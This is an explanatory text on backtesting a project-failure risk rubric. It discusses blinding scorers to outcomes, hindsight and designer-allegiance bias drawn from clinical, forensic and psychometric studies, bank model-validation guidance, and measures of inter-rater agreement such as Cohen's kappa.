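6. The scorers practise on packets from other projects. Each then works alone through the 40 packets in a different random order, noting the passage that supports each item's points and submitting each score before opening the next packet.
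7. When the last score is in, the outcome holder locks the file, sends a copy to somebody outside the team, and only then adds the outcomes.

The random order matters because scorers may become stricter or more careless as they go. If the 20 failures came first, that drift would look like a difference between failures and survivors. The scorers also shouldn't know that half the projects failed, or they may try to give equal numbers of high and low scores.

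The editor shouldn't see the list of outcomes either. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received but relies on a summary by a researcher who does. The researcher may play some details up or down, which biases the committee's verdict even though its members are blinded. An editor who knows a project failed might similarly keep an alarming memo they would otherwise have cut. Editors see the original names and will recognise some projects, so they need written rules, and a second editor should prepare a few of the same packets for comparison.

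Outsiders are easier to blind than people who already work with the cases. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed 125 trials in leading medical journals in which at least some of those involved knew who was getting which treatment. Only 26% of the trials reported blinding the outcome assessors, and 51% did not say whether they had. Among trials whose assessors had no other role, 71% reported blinding them, compared with 24% of trials in which the patients' own doctors or carers assessed the outcomes.

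### What the second set of scores measures

Suppose the agency's analysts first scored the projects knowing the outcomes, and new scorers then scored them blind. The average scores are:

| Scoring | Failures | Survivors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known | 6.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Outcomes hidden | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

The estimate of bias is the change in the gap:

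(6.8 − 3.9) − (5.6 − 4.1) = 2.9 − 1.5 = 1.4

If nothing else differed between the two runs, knowing the outcomes accounted for 1.4 points of the original gap, or almost half. If scores within each group are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

The calculation uses the gap because the scorers' overall strictness doesn't affect it. If the new scorers give every project half a point less than the analysts would have, both averages fall by half a point and the gap stays the same. The split between failures and survivors is less reliable. In the table, hindsight seems to have mostly raised the scores of failures, but the results would look the same if it had raised failures by 0.7 and lowered survivors by 0.7, and the new scorers were half a point stricter.

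With only 40 projects, the estimate is also imprecise. Suppose the change from the first score to the second has a standard deviation of 1.5 points among the failures and among the survivors. The standard error of the 1.4-point estimate is then √(1.5²/20 + 1.5²/20), or 0.47, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. The analysts could be fairly sure that the gap had shrunk, but not by how much.

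### Other reasons for the gap to shrink

The blinded run also used different scorers and edited packets, and either change could have reduced the gap. New scorers may be more reluctant to give very high or very low scores. Editing may remove the detail that made a warning sign convincing, and unsure scorers tend to choose the middle of the scale. Some of the original gap may also have been luck, if the analysts kept this rubric because it did best on their first scores.

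Hróbjartsson and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients. They checked each trial for five other explanations for the differences: a long delay between the two assessments, different kinds of assessor, different procedures, blinding that may not have worked, and patients whom only one assessor had seen. The kind of assessor and the procedure may have affected the results. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better by 0.30 standard deviations where the two assessors came from different professions, and by 0.13 where they were of the same type. The difference was also 0.30 where the procedures differed, such as a live examination and a video, and 0.09 where they were the same. These estimates are too rough to establish that the assessors or procedures caused the larger differences. The only trial free of all five problems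 had a difference of 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The agency can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. It assigns new scorers at random to three groups and compares them with the original analysts (the gaps are again invented):

| Scorers | Packets | Outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysts | Full | Known | 2.9 |
| New scorers | Full | Told | 2.7 |
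| New scorers | Edited | Told | 2.4 |
| New scorers | Edited | Hidden | 1.5 |

In this example, changing the scorers reduces the 1.4-point gap by 0.2, editing the packets by 0.3, and hiding the outcomes by 0.9, so only 0.9 points came from knowing the outcomes. Each group needs several scorers, since otherwise one person's habits could account for the difference.

If the agency can run only one comparison, it should use edited packets throughout and vary whether the scorers know the outcomes. Four scorers would be enough for a small version. Two would score projects 1 to 20 blind and then projects 21 to 40 with the outcomes attached. The other two would score projects 21 to 40 blind and then projects 1 to 20 with the outcomes. The blind half has to come first because seeing some of the outcomes would teach the scorers what failures look like. The order could still affect the result, but only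 if practice changes the scores of failures and survivors by different amounts.

The blinded scores should be the main result of the backtest. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a general review, warns that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias afterwards. Subtracting 1.2 points from every failed project's score would correct only the average. The blinded result can be slightly too pessimistic, because a scorer in 2018 would have had the full packet. Adding back the 0.3 points lost to editing gives a gap of 1.8 and an AUC of about 0.74, assuming the effects are additive.

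### Checking that the blinding held

In medical trials, researchers sometimes ask patients or assessors to guess who received which treatment. An index proposed by the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues in 2004 summarises the answers for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if everybody guesses correctly, 0 on average if they guess at random, and −1 if everybody is wrong. Researchers calculate it separately for each group because a combined figure can hide differences between them. For example, if all the patients think they received the real drug, the index is 1 in the treated group and −1 in the placebo group.

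In the agency's test, the scorers guess whether each project failed. One scorer's answers might look like this:

| Projects | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 13 | 4 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 20 survivors | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.30 |

In a drug trial, values this high would suggest that the blinding had failed, and a common rule of thumb is to treat anything above 0.2 as a warning. Here the index can exceed 0.2 without a leak, because a good packet should help a scorer predict the outcome. With a blinded gap of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 2, a scorer who guesses "failed" whenever the score is above the midpoint between the two averages will be right about 65% of the time in each group. That alone would give an index of 0.65 − 0.35, or about 0.3. The index for failures is higher than that, but with 20 projects, chance alone often moves it by 0.2.

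The scorers therefore also have to say whether they recognised each project. The form can ask, "Do you know which project this is, or how it ended? If so, name it." They should answer right after scoring each packet, while they still remember it. They should guess the outcomes only after all the scores are locked, because asking for a guess after every packet would encourage them to think about outcomes while scoring the rest.

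Suppose a scorer names seven projects correctly, six of them failures. The analysts can recalculate the gap without those seven, but a smaller gap wouldn't prove that recognition had raised the scores, because the best-known failures may also have had the worst files. A better test is to give the seven packets to someone who doesn't recognise them and compare the scores. This still relies on scorers noticing and admitting when a project is familiar. A language model needs a different check, since it may identify a project from details that mean nothing to a human scorer.

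### Projects that everyone recognises

For a few notorious projects, the agency may not find a qualified scorer who doesn't know the outcome. Kahan, Cro and colleagues describe two British trials with a similar problem. One compared policies for giving blood transfusions to patients with internal bleeding. Each hospital followed a single policy, so all its doctors knew which treatment their patients were getting. The researchers therefore counted a new bleed only if an internal examination, surgery or scan showed blood, rather than letting the doctors judge from symptoms.

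The other trial compared treatments for fluid around the lungs, and its outcome was whether a patient needed another drainage procedure. A doctor who knew the treatment could order the procedure alone if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space. Otherwise, that doctor had to reach agreement with a doctor who didn't know the treatment, and the chief investigator, who was also blinded, settled any dispute.

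The agency could do something similar. A scorer who recognises a project could still calculate its budget and schedule overruns from the figures. For the item on untried technology, that scorer would have to agree with a colleague who had read only the edited packet. A rubric with only countable items could miss real warning signs, though, just as the bleeding trial may have missed a few patients who were too ill for an examination.

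### Evidence from medical trials

Some medical trials have two people judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. These trials are the closest large body of evidence on what blinded re-scoring would find. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were mostly matters of judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

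They measured each treatment's effect with an odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio, so a result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, so if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.50, unblinded assessors would typically find 0.32.

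Across the trials, changing the unblinded verdict for a median of 3% of patients would have removed this difference. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors gave the same verdict for a median of 78% of patients. Disagreements were more common in the treated group (28% of patients) than in the control group (16%). The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer bad outcomes than the blinded ones among treated patients and 18% fewer among control patients, so they were more lenient with both groups, but especially with the one they expected to do well.

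The 2013 review covers scores on a scale, which are more like rubric scores. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40), or 68% of the blinded effect of 0.34. But the trials varied widely. In one comparison of two wrinkle fillers, the effect was 0.47 standard deviations when blinded assessors looked at photographs and 1.57 when the treating doctors looked at the patients. Several other trials showed no difference, and in a few the unblinded assessors were slightly less favourable to the new treatment, perhaps because some assessors overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves.

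Researchers have also compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials of similar treatments. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, pooled four such studies and found no average effect of blinding when objective and subjective outcomes were analysed together. They reported exaggeration for subjective outcomes, but those figures came from Hróbjartsson's reviews of trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, so they are not independent support.

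The main contrary evidence is MetaBLIND, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). Hróbjartsson also helped lead it. Its main test of blinding assessors used only subjective outcomes and still found no average difference. The exaggeration also did not grow as outcomes became more subjective. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later combined the available studies and found exaggeration with both kinds of comparison. The table shows the main results for yes-or-no outcomes.

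| Source | Comparison | Amount of evidence | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Same patients | 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Same patients | 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Mostly different trials | 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Page and colleagues | Different trials, all outcomes | 4 studies | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
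| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, subjective outcomes | 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

(The last row also includes some outcomes measured on a scale, converted to odds ratios.)

Pitre and colleagues also give a figure of 1.04 for studies that adjusted for how well trials concealed the next patient's treatment from the people enrolling them. That figure comes only from MetaBLIND, a study of 397 trials, so it is not a second result in MetaBLIND's favour.

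Moustgaard and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Blinding may matter less than most researchers think. But unblinded trials may differ in ways that make treatments look weaker, for example by including a wider range of patients, and this could cancel any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Some trials may have been wrongly classified as blinded or unblinded. And where researchers believe blinding is essential, every trial may be blinded, which leaves no unblinded trials for comparison. The interval also allows for an exaggeration of up to 14%. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials continue to use blinding until somebody has repeated the study.

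Comparisons of the same patients are more convincing on the narrower question of whether knowledge influences an assessor, because differences between trials can't distort them. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. The 2013 review gives little sign that researchers mainly publish such comparisons when they find a large bias. The difference was only 0.07 standard deviations in the four trials whose main aim was to study assessor bias, compared with 0.27 in the other 12.

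### How far this applies to rubrics

A backtest scorer who knows the outcome when judging the earlier warning signs is in a similar position to a trial assessor who knows the treatment when judging the outcome. Both often use a vague scale, so some bias in the expected direction is likely in backtests too, though its size could be quite different from that in trials.

Knowing the outcome may bias a backtest more than knowing the treatment biases a clinical trial. A scorer who knows that a project failed also knows which answer would make the rubric look good, whereas an assessor who knows that a patient received a new drug knows only that the patient may have improved. Some assessors may also be sceptical of a new drug, but few scorers would expect a failed project to have had fewer warning signs than a successful one. On the other hand, trial assessors often treat the patients themselves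 and may hope that they have improved, while an outside scorer may not care how the test turns out.

The trial results are easier to convert into an AUC than those of the hindsight experiments, because their standard deviations include real differences between patients, just as those of rubric scores include real differences between projects. If knowing the outcomes widened the gap by the trials' average of 0.23 standard deviations, a true AUC of 0.70 would become 0.75. The 1.4 points in the agency's example equal 0.7 standard deviations, about three times that average, though the wrinkle trial shows that larger differences can occur. Because the results vary so much, the agency can't use a published average to estimate how biased its own scorers are and has to re-score its own projects.

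### What PROBAST asks about blinding

PROBAST uses 20 questions to rate a prediction model's risk of bias, and two of them are about blinding. The first is whether people assessed the predictors without knowing the outcomes, and the 2025 update, the PROBAST+AI checklist, keeps it. The second is whether people determined the outcomes without knowing the predictors. For the agency, the first question applies to the scorers and the second to the outcome holder, who might be more inclined to call a troubled project a failure after seeing that it had scored 9.

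Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, tested whether models rated as having a high risk of bias did worse on new patients. They used 556 cardiovascular models and measured the percentage change in the part of the AUC above 0.5. The median change was −0.9% for low-risk models and −11.7% for high-risk models, which is roughly a fall in AUC from 0.77 to 0.74. The low-risk figure comes from only 28 tests, compared with 1,113 for the high-risk figure, because 95% of the models had a high risk of bias.

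This supports the checklist as a whole but provides little evidence about blinding. A single flaw is enough for a high-risk rating, and most of the flaws were in the statistical analysis, such as too few cases or poor handling of missing data. Venema and colleagues rated most of the models with a short, six-question version, none of which covers whether the people who assessed the predictors knew the outcomes. Many predictors of heart disease, such as age and blood pressure, leave little room for judgement, so blinding probably matters more for a rubric like the agency's.

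## When the people who built a score also apply it

Even when the scorers can't see the outcomes, the agency still has to choose who they are. Its analysts know the rubric better than anyone, which is a reason to have them apply it. But they also want it to succeed, and studies of other scores have often reported better results when the designers ran the test themselves.

### Four jobs in a backtest

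A backtest involves four jobs. In the agency's first test, its analysts did all of them.

| Job | Task | What that person should not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Writes the rubric and the scoring manual | How the test projects ended, where possible |
| Scorer | Applies the rubric to the packets | How the projects ended |
| Outcome holder | Decides which projects failed | The scores |
| Statistician | Compares scores with outcomes, following a frozen plan | The outcomes, until the scores are locked |

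People who apply a score they built have to decide how to score unclear items. Suppose the manual gives 2 points to a project that "depends heavily" on one supplier, and a project's packet shows contracts with two firms that share an owner. A builder could defend either 1 or 2 points, and may choose 2 if they know the project failed or 1 if they know it survived.

Blinding largely prevents this, but builders know things about the rubric that they never wrote down. A builder may remember that the supplier item was meant to cover firms with a common owner, although the manual doesn't mention ownership. The test then measures both the rubric and the builder's memory of its purpose, and staff who have only the manual may get worse results.

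Builders who also analyse the results can pick the cut-off that works best, drop a project that weakens the result or redefine failure. They also decide whether to publish the result. Suppose a rubric has a true AUC of 0.65, and its builders test it on many samples, each with 20 failures and 20 survivors. By chance, the measured AUC will be 0.70 or higher in about 28% of the tests. If the builders publish only those, the published AUCs will average about 0.75, even if every scorer was blind and honest.

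### The diagnostic odds ratio

Much of the evidence on designers testing their own tools comes as a diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a score separates two groups at one cut-off. Suppose the agency flags every project that scores 4 or more. In the earlier sample of 20 failures and 20 survivors, the results were:

| | Failed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (4–10) | 18 | 8 |
| Not flagged (0–3) | 2 | 12 |

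The odds of a flag are 18 to 2, or 9, for a failure and 8 to 12, or 0.67, for a survivor. The diagnostic odds ratio is 9 divided by 0.67, which is 13.5. A useless score has a ratio of 1. If the sample included all 180 survivors from the register, 72 would have a flag and 108 would not, and the ratio would still be 13.5. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to compare studies with different failure rates.

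The ratio can change a lot with the cut-off. Suppose a weaker rubric gives these results for 20 failures and 20 survivors:

| Cut-off | Failures flagged | Survivors flagged | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 11 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 6 or more | 9 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 7 or more | 5 | 3 | 1.9 |

A builder who chooses 6 after seeing this table can report a ratio of 3.3, nearly twice what either neighbouring cut-off gives.

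### Violence risk tools tested by their designers

Psychologists use risk tools to judge whether a prisoner or psychiatric patient is likely to be violent, and their judgment can affect whether that person goes free. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examined whether nine common tools predicted better when one of a tool's designers was an author of the study. It covered 104 samples from 83 studies, with 30,165 people, about 31% of whom offended during an average follow-up of four and a half years.

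For 65 of the samples, Singh and colleagues got the figures directly from the original researchers. They used the cut-offs in the tools' manuals, so little of the result can be due to designers picking a flattering cut-off for a particular study. The main analysis covered 94 samples and compared people at moderate or high risk with those at low risk.

| Studies compared | Ratio with a designer as author | Ratio in independent studies | p-value |
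|---|---|---|---|
| All, main analysis | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| All, with translators counted as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| Tools with a fixed scoring formula | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Tools that guide a professional's judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers | 8.73 | 3.07 | 0.34 |

If the diagnostic odds ratio *D* is the same at every cut-off, it converts to an AUC:

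AUC = *D*(*D* − 1 − ln *D*) / (*D* − 1)²

The AUC is about 0.77 in studies by a tool's designers and 0.68 in independent studies. The difference is large enough to matter when deciding whether to use a tool.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because only 12 of the 104 samples, from ten studies, had a designer among the authors. When Singh and colleagues instead grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk, the designers' ratio was still about 1.4 times the independent one, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

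The two sets of studies also covered different tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 32 tested the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, while none of the designers' samples did. The PCL-R is a personality measure, so it may predict offending less well than tools designed to do so. The designers' studies also more often predicted violence alone rather than offending in general. Adjusting for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the people studied did not shrink the estimated effect, but it made the estimate less certain (p = 0.08).

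Singh and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to journal articles. The evidence for this is weak, because only two of the designers' samples came from other sources, and the ratio for those two was even higher.

The designers' results varied no more than would be expected by chance, while the independent results varied widely. Designers may use their tools in the same careful way each time, and they may also leave disappointing studies unpublished. Either could explain the consistency.

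In 25 of the 83 studies, an author had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 articles disclosed this as a conflict of interest, so readers would have had trouble taking it into account. Six of the 16 journals asked authors to disclose such conflicts. Editors may have left out some statements that authors did provide.

### Bias or better use of the tool

Designers may get better results simply because they apply their tools more faithfully. They know what each item means, train their scorers well and follow the manual. Psychologists were debating this before 2013, and Singh and colleagues summarise the arguments.

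In 2008, Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini compared studies of three tools for adult offenders. The average correlation between score and outcome was 0.37 when a designer of the tool was an author of the study and 0.28 when none was. But they used only published studies, some of which covered the same people.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of the three tools, asked in the title of their 2010 reply whether the cause was "allegiance or fidelity". They reanalysed the research on their two tools, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, and found similar AUCs in studies by the designers and by independent researchers. In her master's thesis, Laura Guy, whose supervisors had designed other risk tools, also found no difference.

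Singh and colleagues point out that Harris, Rice and Quinsey ran no statistical tests, and that Guy relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which can hide a real difference. Their objection to the use of the AUC is less convincing, because a difference as large as the one they found should normally show up in the AUC too.

Singh and colleagues could test the fidelity explanation only weakly with their data. The designer effect remained after they adjusted for the scorers' training and the agreement between scorers. But the original studies reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples and agreement for only 56, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the details to examine fidelity properly.

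Even if designers get better results only because they apply their tools more faithfully, those results can mislead other users. A prison that buys a tool gets the manual and perhaps some training, so independent studies are a better guide to the accuracy it can expect. If the agency plans to give its rubric to project offices across the government, it should test how well those offices can use it.

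### A questionnaire with little room for scorers' judgement

Designers may get better results even when scorers have almost nothing to decide. Patients usually fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening form for depression, themselves. Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, compared studies connected to the form's developers with independent ones. They counted a study as connected if a developer was an author, if its authors acknowledged working with a developer, or if Pfizer, which had funded the form's development, also funded the study. They also counted later work by some of the developers' co-authors as connected.

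Doctors can score the form by applying a rule based on the official criteria for depression, or by adding up the points and using a cut-off of 10. Each study checked the results against a structured diagnostic interview.

| Scoring method | Studies | Number | Depressed patients detected | Others correctly cleared | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic rule | Connected | 7 | 77% | 94% | 64.4 |
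| | Independent | 20 | 48% | 94% | 15.1 |
| Total of 10 or more | Connected | 5 | 87% | 87% | 49.3 |
| | Independent | 26 | 76% | 88% | 25.0 |

With the diagnostic rule, the form missed about a quarter of depressed patients in the connected studies and about half in the independent ones.

Manea and colleagues list several explanations other than bias. In the studies of the diagnostic rule, all the connected teams that worked in another language used a suitable translation, compared with 6 of 11 independent teams. Connected teams were also more likely to hold the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, before a patient's condition had much time to change. In the studies of the cut-off, connected teams were less likely to report that the person interpreting the questionnaire didn't know the diagnosis, which could have raised the accuracy they measured.

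Translation probably explains only part of the gap. The difference remained significant when Manea and colleagues kept only studies in English or with an adequate translation, and again when they kept only studies that used the same diagnostic interview. There were too few studies connected to the developers to test whether developers had left poor results unpublished, so Manea and colleagues decline to say whether the developers' involvement biased the results. Their comparison still suggests that a self-completed form isn't enough to protect a test from differences between research teams.

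### How much outside testing changes the AUC

In medicine more widely, who tests a model seems to matter less. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis and colleagues followed 127 new models for predicting patients' risk. Researchers had tested only 32 of them on new patients, and an entirely different team had done so for only 22.

The median AUC was 0.04 lower than in the original study when the new team included some of the original authors, and 0.05 lower when it included none. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when some of the developers took part, and overfitting or differences between patients could explain it. The drop was only 0.01 larger without them, whereas Singh and colleagues' main analysis implies a gap of about 0.09.

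One likely reason is that many medical predictors require little interpretation by the scorer, unlike many items in the violence tools or the agency's rubric. Developers may also have chosen not to retest their least promising models, or not to publish the results, and a comparison of published tests would not show this.

### Tools for predicting extremist violence

Some scores have hardly any independent tests. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies of six tools. Thirteen were about the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs for terrorist violence. The tool's lead developer wrote or co-wrote most of those 13 studies and may receive royalties from its sale.

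Researchers in the 20 studies never scored people first and then waited to see what they did. Four of the studies compared TRAP-18 totals for people who had and had not committed extremist violence, and the average correlation between total and violence was 0.62. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues consider this unusually high, since established tools for predicting violence or reoffending usually reach 0.30 to 0.48, and they warn that hindsight may have raised the attackers' scores.

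The developer's involvement alone can't explain the high average. The lowest of the four correlations, 0.21, came from a study that the lead developer, Reid Meloy, co-wrote. The highest, 0.82, came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent. Hindsight and small samples are at least as plausible explanations.

A tool can also look more reliable in research than in practice. Two experienced researchers who scored cases with another tool, the ERG22+, agreed closely, but the practitioners who used it agreed much less. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues call for independent tests. For the agency's purposes, ordinary staff should do the scoring in these tests.

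### Experts who thought they were working for one side

Designers and outsiders differ in many ways besides their stake in the result, so comparisons of published studies can't show that the stake changes how people score. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested the effect of a stake directly in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and randomly assigned which side each expert seemed to be working for.

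The experts had two days of free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99, a more structured tool for sexual offenders. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they came back three weeks later and met a lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. He spoke to them for about 15 minutes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes his remarks as slightly biased but realistic. The defence version, for example, stressed that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend. He also hinted at more paid work.

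On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen in court. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, whereas ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A score of 30 or more usually counts as high, so six points can change the conclusion. The differences on the Static-99 were smaller, probably because scoring it requires less judgement.

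Only four experts guessed the case was not real. When the researchers later sent the experts the scores, many still thought other kinds of expert were the biased ones. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

The effect may not appear in every kind of judgement. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, people playing expert witnesses judged whether a statement was credible. Their ratings did not differ significantly by which side had hired them, although those working for the defence paid more attention to evidence against the statement.

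A stake in the outcome can also affect how experts interpret a score they agree on. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 survey of 109 experts by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues. Experts working for the prosecution were far more likely to use figures from a high-risk group, which make a person with the same score look more dangerous. People who build a score have similar freedom when they choose its cut-off after the test.

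The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study had not designed either tool, and they had much less at stake than a team that has spent a year on a rubric. But they always knew which scores would help their side, because a higher score helped the prosecution in every case. Blinded builders would have to guess which scores would help them.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and these eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than the rest. If the agency's analysts recruit the scorers, they may end up with people who already like the rubric. Somebody else should choose the scorers, before anyone has seen their scores.

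### Testing builders against trained outsiders

To separate bias from skill, the agency can have the analysts who built the score and a group of trained outsiders score the same blinded packets. The test needs new projects because the analysts already know how the original 40 ended.

1. The outcome holder obtains 40 finished projects from another agency, 20 failures and 20 survivors, and an editor blinds the packets.
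2. The outsiders learn the rubric from the manual and practise on other projects. If they have a question, the trainer may only point them to a passage in the manual.
3. The builders and the outsiders score all 40 packets, each working alone. Anyone who recognises a project reports it.
4. The statistician calculates the average score that each group gave each project, and then the AUC for each group.

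The analysts' first test, in which they knew the outcomes, had an AUC of 0.85. The new test might turn out in either of these ways:

| Builders' AUC | Outsiders' AUC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.68 | The builders apply the rubric better than the manual teaches it |
| 0.69 | 0.68 | The builders have little extra skill |

In the second case, the drop from 0.85 could come from hiding the outcomes or from having fitted the rubric to the first 40 projects. In the earlier blinded run, outsiders scored the original projects with an AUC of 0.70. They did almost as well on new projects, so fitting the rubric to the old ones probably explains little of the drop.

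With only 40 projects, the comparison is rough. If both groups' AUCs are near 0.70 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the AUCs is about ±0.15. About 85 projects would reduce it to ±0.10.

The disagreements are useful even if the AUCs are too close to tell apart. For each item on which the groups differ, the statistician can ask each group which passage it relied on and which rule it applied. If the builders followed a rule in the manual that the outsiders missed, the outsiders need more training. If the rule isn't in the manual, the builders should add it and test the new version on fresh packets.

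A team with too few people for four separate jobs should at least keep the people who built the score from applying it. One person can be both outcome holder and statistician if they fix the definition of failure and the analysis plan in advance and see no scores until the list of failures is final.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. American supervisors used to be fairly specific about who should check these models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the people validating a model were generally supposed to be staff who had not developed it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the work, but an independent party had to review it critically and carry out further checks.

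The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that document in April 2026. It still calls for objective experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to get a model changed, and it warns that developers and validators can have conflicting incentives. But it drops the general expectation that validators should come from outside the development team. Under the new guidance, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its staff.

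This makes some sense, since Murrie and colleagues' experts were outsiders and still leaned towards the side that paid them. The drawback is that an outsider can check who did a validation much more easily than how rigorous it was.

The new American guidance is also not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* makes independent validation one of its five principles.

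Even if the agency were a large American bank, the 2026 guidance would probably not cover its rubric. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and adding up five items in a spreadsheet seems to fit that exclusion. Using a language model to do the scoring would not bring the rubric under the guidance either, because generative AI is outside its scope. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another American bank supervisor, said that the supervisory agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

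## Measuring agreement between scorers

The agency's blinded run uses at least two scorers, who will sometimes score the same project differently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which scorers working separately give the same case the same score. If it is low, a project's score depends partly on who read its packet, and even a good rubric will predict poorly.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

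Suppose two scorers each sort the 40 projects into high and low risk.

| | B: high | B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| A: low | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

They agree on 14 + 16 = 30 projects, so their percentage agreement is 75%. Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each project would agree with scorer A about half the time.

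Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To find pₑ, we assume each scorer keeps the same overall share of highs and lows but assigns them at random. Scorer A calls 50% of the projects high and B calls 45% high, so both would say "high" 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the time and "low" 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.50, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. The scorers achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

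### When one category is rare

Kappa can be low even when scorers agree on nearly everything. Suppose scorers A and B judge whether the main supplier of each of 40 projects was close to bankruptcy, and few were. Both say yes for one project and no for 34. For the other five, only A says yes to three and only B says yes to two.

Agreement is now 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. But A says yes for only four projects and B for only three, so they would agree 84% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.875 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.22, less than half the earlier value, although the scorers disagree half as often. A single project can also change kappa substantially. If both scorers had said no for the one project where both said yes, kappa would be −0.06.

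*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide which dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed, with the vets still disagreeing on seven, kappa rose to 0.77.

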